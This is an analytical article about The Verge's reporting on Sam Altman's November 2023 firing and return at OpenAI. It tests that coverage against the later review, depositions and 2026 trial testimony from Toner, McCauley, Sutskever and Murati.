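That morning Altman expected a board of five. By evening he was proposing the three people who became the initial board, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Smith worried that Summers was "so mercurial" and called the choice too risky, since Summers would help decide Altman's future. Altman was also unhappy with the arrangement, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the Microsoft executives could live with it. Nadella asked for Summers' phone number.

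### The terms of Altman's return

OpenAI announced the three directors, so Patel and Heath did not need unnamed sources to report them in *Sam Altman to return as CEO of OpenAI* (2023). Their own reporting added that D'Angelo was staying to give the previous board some representation. The initial board's main job would be to choose an expanded board of up to nine people, on which both Microsoft and Altman wanted seats. Both sides had agreed to an investigation, "presumably" by an outside law firm. The deal was done except for some last-minute paperwork, but the power struggle seemed "not yet completely over".

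The investigation went ahead much as they described. In December, Taylor announced that he and Summers had interviewed several leading law firms and chosen WilmerHale. But "Both sides have agreed" makes the bargaining sound friendlier than it was. According to Axios (2023), in *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat*, the outgoing board had secured, among other things, the investigation, which was to cover Altman's conduct as well as the firing. Bloomberg's December article reported that Altman had wanted the directors to issue a statement clearing him of wrongdoing, and that they had refused.

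Patel and Heath also wrote that Shear had "at one point threatened to resign" unless the board could provide documents or other evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. Bloomberg reported this first. *Emmett Shear threatening to leave OpenAI* (Horetski, 2023) relayed Bloomberg's report while the outcome was still open, and Gizmodo (2023) also credited Bloomberg. Patel and Heath introduced the claim with "We are told", which suggests that they had their own source, though that person may also have been Bloomberg's source.

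The threat is plausible, because Shear had promised employees on Sunday night that he would hire an independent investigator, and on Monday Heath and Patel reported that he had been unable to get the board's detailed reasoning in writing. But he does not seem to have publicly confirmed or denied the threat. When the deal was announced, he wrote only that he was "deeply pleased" after about 72 "very intense" hours and that this path "maximized safety", as Taylor (2023) quoted him in *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement*.

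### Who got a seat

A week after the deal, Heath reported that Microsoft would become a non-voting observer on the board. The headline, *Microsoft joins OpenAI’s board with Sam Altman officially back as CEO* (2023), overstates this, because an observer is not a director, but the article describes the role correctly. Heath had little need for unnamed sources this time, since OpenAI had announced the arrangement and he had the memos that Altman and Taylor sent to employees.

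Earlier that day, *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* (Meyer, 2023) had relayed reports by The Information and Reuters that the enlarged board would have no seats for Microsoft or other investors. An observer's role is compatible with those reports, but it leaves open whether Microsoft had ever wanted a vote. Patel and Heath wrote on the 22nd that it had, but gave no separate source for the claim. Nadella had told Bloomberg TV that "surprises are bad" and that Microsoft would "definitely want some governance changes", but *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023) described it as unclear whether he would push for directors of his own. GeekWire later wrote that Nadella had publicly said Microsoft didn't want a seat. The Verge's sources may have known of a private request, or they may have mistaken Nadella's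 demand to be kept informed for a demand to vote.

Microsoft never got a voting seat, and it gave up its observer role in July 2024, after about seven months. Altman, who had wanted a seat, rejoined the board in 2024. Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined in March of that year.

The forecast of up to nine directors was also close. By May 2026 the board had eight members: Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi and the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman. Summers had been a ninth until he resigned in November 2025, after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Taylor and D'Angelo remained from the initial board, with Taylor still chair, although he had said in November 2023 that he would step away once the transition was complete.

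## Why Altman was fired

Patel and Heath first explained the firing in two sentences near the end of their Saturday scoop. Multiple sources told them that Sutskever had been "instrumental" in removing Altman, and that his role in "the coup" suggested a power struggle between the company's research and product sides.

Only the part of the explanation about Sutskever described an event. The rest was the sources' interpretation, and Patel and Heath did not name any product, budget or decision that the two sides had fought over. The explanation was easy to believe because Sutskever led OpenAI's researchers and Altman was the public face of ChatGPT.

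### Other explanations from that week

The Verge's live page carried a different explanation the same day. Davis relayed an Axios report on a memo in which Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told employees that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Lightcap called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". He wrote that he could say this "definitively", although he was not a director and the board had published no details.

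In a note posted at about 1AM on Monday, Shear (2023) also ruled out safety as the reason, at least in part. He said he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the directors had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". Their reasoning was "completely different", he wrote, but he did not say what it was. He had presumably heard it only in conversation, since he could not get a detailed written version. Heath and Patel reported that OpenAI's investors had not received one either.

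Lawler relayed the most useful clue, from Business Insider, in one sentence. Sutskever had reportedly given employees two explanations for the firing: Altman had assigned the same project to two people, and he had given two board members different opinions about a member of staff. These explanations are much closer to what the directors later said under oath than the struggle between research and product is, though they must have seemed like minor reasons to fire the head of the world's best-known AI company.

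The word "coup" made that struggle sound more plausible, because it implies that one faction seized power from another. Sutskever objected to the word at the time. He told employees that they could call the firing a coup, but that he saw it as "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", according to a passage that Mowshowitz quoted. The Verge still used the word in the line under the headline of a May 2024 article on the firing, two months after WilmerHale had found that the board acted within its discretion.

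### The Q* reports

On 22 November, Reuters and The Information reported that an OpenAI model called Q* could solve simple mathematics problems. Researchers involved reportedly thought it could be a step toward artificial general intelligence. Reuters also linked Q* to the firing, reporting that Murati had told employees that a letter about it "precipitated the board's actions".

Heath published a response from OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held Bolton, who said that Murati had told employees what the media reports were about but had not commented on whether they were accurate. Her statement disputed Reuters' account of what Murati had said but did not deny that a letter existed. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress had played no part in the firing.

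Heath handled this well by setting out the claim, the company's narrow rebuttal and the source's broader one, and leaving readers to see that they conflicted. He was less careful with the heading, which called Q* a "breakthrough on the path to AGI" although the reports had not established this.

Later evidence supports Heath's source on the more important point, that research progress did not lead to the firing. The outside review found that the pace of development was not a reason for it. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner, in her May 2024 podcast interview, rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened the directors. McCauley confirmed six specific grievances in her deposition, and Q* was not among them. It is less clear whether anyone sent the board a letter, since the directors could have received one and fired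 Altman for other reasons. The research seems to have been real, because Altman called the reports an "unfortunate leak" when Heath asked about them a week later.

### The interview of 29 November

Heath interviewed Altman and Murati on the day Altman formally returned. Near the end, he asked Altman why he thought the board had fired him, and Altman said there would be an independent review. Heath then asked why the board had lost trust in him, which Altman called "a better question for them". Altman had just written on X about "real misunderstandings" with the directors, but he would not tell Heath what they were. The only reason he gave for not discussing the matter was that he did not want to interfere with the review.

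Other outlets noticed how little the interview explained, including BGR in *Sam Altman Won't Explain Why OpenAI Fired Him*. PC Gamer's *Triumphant OpenAI CEO spends a whole interview dodging questions* counted five questions about the firing and no answers. Their complaint was about Altman, since Heath had asked the right questions and told readers in his introduction that Altman had "repeatedly declined" to answer the main one. Heath later helped Altman a little by suggesting that the cause "seems like it was disagreements, not malfeasance". Lightcap had said much the same in his memo, but nobody outside the company could yet check the claim.

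Murati's answers now look stranger than Altman's because she knew a good deal more than they suggested. When Altman would not explain his silence, she said "We don't know" and "You'd have to ask Ilya that." Ten days earlier, according to messages Field reported in 2026, she had texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". She may have found those reasons inadequate, and she later testified that the board had not been transparent.

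Heath also asked whether OpenAI's approach to safety work would change. "No," Murati said. "This has nothing to do with safety." BGR took this as an on-the-record statement that AI safety had not caused the firing. Her answer was true in the sense Shear had meant, because no known dispute over a dangerous model led to the vote. But several of the directors' complaints were about whether Altman had told the truth about safety reviews, and one of them began with something he had said to Murati.

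### The outside review

WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, they found that the firing followed "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the directors and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors and customers.

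Altman's supporters could point to criticisms of the board, which had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners, and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The lawyers concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but they also found that the board's announcement had accurately stated its reasons. The directors did fire Altman because they thought he had not been candid with them. The summary does not include a judgment on whether they were right.

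OpenAI never published the full findings on why Altman was fired, the question most people wanted answered. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director and the mother of four of Musk's children, testified in 2026 that this worried her "more than anything else" about the aftermath. She believed the company had not told the public what really happened, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She was a witness for Musk's side, but the gap she described is evident in the summary.

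### What the directors said

Toner explained some of the board's reasons two months after the review ended, and Lawler (2024) reported her examples for The Verge in *Former OpenAI board member explains why they fired Sam Altman*. Toner said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. She said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, and had given them inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions". She also said that after she published a research paper that angered him, he lied to other directors to get her off the board.

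She also said the board had acted in secret because the directors expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them once he suspected their plan. This accounts for two of the failings WilmerHale had listed, the lack of warning and the lack of a hearing, but it doesn't excuse the thin explanation the board gave after removing him.

Bret Taylor, replying for OpenAI, said the company was "disappointed" that Toner kept revisiting these issues. He repeated the review's list of things that had not caused the firing and noted that more than 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's return. None of this contradicted Toner's accusation that Altman was dishonest, because the list did not rule out dishonesty as a cause.

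Hagey's book added detail in 2025. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from the book, describes a board meeting in the winter of 2022 at which Altman said that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

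McCauley confirmed both stories in a deposition that became public early in 2026. Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, picked out the passage for The Verge's subscribers. By then he was a contributing writer with his own newsletter, so one of the reporters behind the research-versus-product explanation was now publishing the evidence for a different one. McCauley agreed that these incidents had contributed to the decision:

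- Altman's slowness over adding an AI safety expert to the board, which she said "exacerbated our concerns";
- his statement that the safety board had approved all three GPT-4 enhancements;
- his failure to tell the directors about the test in India;
- his failure to tell them about ChatGPT before its release;
- his false claim that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board;
- his false claim that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, did not need a safety review.

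A lawyer supplied the list and McCauley mostly answered yes, so it may not match how she would have ranked the incidents. Toner had also discovered the discrepancy over GPT-4, so McCauley's testimony only weakly confirms what Altman said. It is better evidence of what mattered to a second director when she voted. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that, in a part of the deposition that the jury saw, McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" and said that others at OpenAI had begun "copying" Altman's dishonesty. Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior" rather than any one action had led to the firing, Robertson reported on The Verge's trial page.

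Altman has disputed the characterisation of him as dishonest more than the individual incidents. He testified that he had never received money from the startup fund and had held the position only temporarily. He said he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and that anyone else would have faced tax problems. Lopatto and Field also reported that when Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, he answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying". The Mendocino Voice reported that when told Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived them, he said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it.

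Altman still attributed the trouble with the board to "misunderstandings", the word he had declined to explain to Heath in 2023. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to choose between Altman's account and the directors'.

### The Sutskever memo

The Verge was right that Sutskever had been instrumental in the firing. He testified at the trial that he had considered acting against Altman for at least a year before the vote and had spent about that long gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His memo, which he said he wrote at the board's request, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of weakening his executives and setting them against each other. Hagey reported that Sutskever sent Toner the material as self-deleting PDFs, according to TBPN's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025).

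The memo's weakness is that Sutskever had not witnessed much of what it described. In his October 2025 deposition, he said that most of its screenshots came from Murati, and that he believed her and so had not checked some of her accounts with the people they concerned. He conceded that he had known some of these things only secondhand, and said he had learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters. The directors were therefore relying partly on evidence from Murati that Sutskever had selected, which makes WilmerHale's finding that they made no full inquiry more serious.

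Sutskever did not withdraw the accusation. He said in the deposition that he had changed sides in 2023 "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed", and in 2026 he still testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal". His shares may have given him another reason to fear the company's collapse. Heath reported that Sutskever's vested stake was worth $4 billion when the board fired Altman.

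### Murati's part

In November 2023, readers of The Verge knew Murati as an ally of Altman's. As interim CEO she tried to rehire him, and after his return she joined him for the interview with Heath. The coverage was accurate, but it left out what she had done before the firing.

That account began to change in March 2024, when The New York Times reported that Murati had written Altman a private memo questioning his leadership and had taken her concerns to the board. Murati replied that former directors were trying to make her a scapegoat. She said the board had asked her for feedback and she had told it only what she had already told Altman. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024), she also said she had never supported the board's actions and had "fought" them "aggressively". Lawler's article in The Verge that May mentions two executives who gave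 the directors evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative", but still names neither.

In May 2026, Field wrote that by some accounts Murati had more or less started the internal conversation about Altman, and had passed Sutskever screenshots, records of text messages and allegations about Altman's previous job running Y Combinator, which funds start-ups. Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own concerns. She also described Murati as "remarkably passive" after the firing: "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow ..." Toner said Murati was uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced them.

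Murati's complaints began before the board's plan. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman, she wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was creating "chaos and churn", and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly.

More seriously, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she checked with Kwon, who was then the company's top lawyer, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". She sent the model for review anyway. Asked whether Altman had been telling her the truth, she said no. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "Not always" when asked more broadly whether, by the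 autumn of 2023, she had found Altman candid, truthful and honest.

Even so, Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She said her criticism was "completely management related". That is consistent with wanting him to stay, since people often complain about a boss they do not want fired. It is harder to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Both have reasons to slant their accounts, Sutskever to share the responsibility and Murati to say she had always opposed the removal, since she led the campaign to bring Altman back.

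The Verge could hardly have reported Murati's role that week. Altman's allies were working with her and may not have known about it, and the directors who knew were withholding her name. The omission still misled readers. Two of the company's most senior executives had brought the board similar complaints, but because the coverage showed Murati entirely on Altman's side, the firing looked like the work of one researcher and three outsiders.

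### A struggle over the board

Murati, who supplied much of the evidence against Altman, had earlier made some complaints from the product side, which also weakens the idea that the conflict was between research and product. In her 2022 document, she complained about the pressure to reach $100 million in revenue by whatever means. But she also wrote that Altman and the other executives did not agree on the importance of the applied AI team, which turned research into products, and that "doing what the users want" was not in OpenAI's DNA.

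The clearest evidence of the dispute about commercial priorities concerns the choice of new board members. Toner testified that before the firing, the directors were considering AI safety experts, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, for empty seats. She said Altman generally proposed people with "more of a commercial startup background", and his resistance helped keep the board deadlocked.

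Altman had also tried to remove D'Angelo from the board. According to Toner's deposition, which Heath quoted, Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large because Quora's chatbot service, Poe, used AI models from several companies. The directors had recently agreed to object only to people closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, which Quora was not doing. Brockman then offered a different reason for removing him. Toner concluded that both men were looking for an excuse because D'Angelo had begun overseeing the company more actively. If she is right, the sources who told The Verge about a power struggle were right that there was one but misidentified the sides. D'Angelo kept his seat and voted to fire Altman seven months later.
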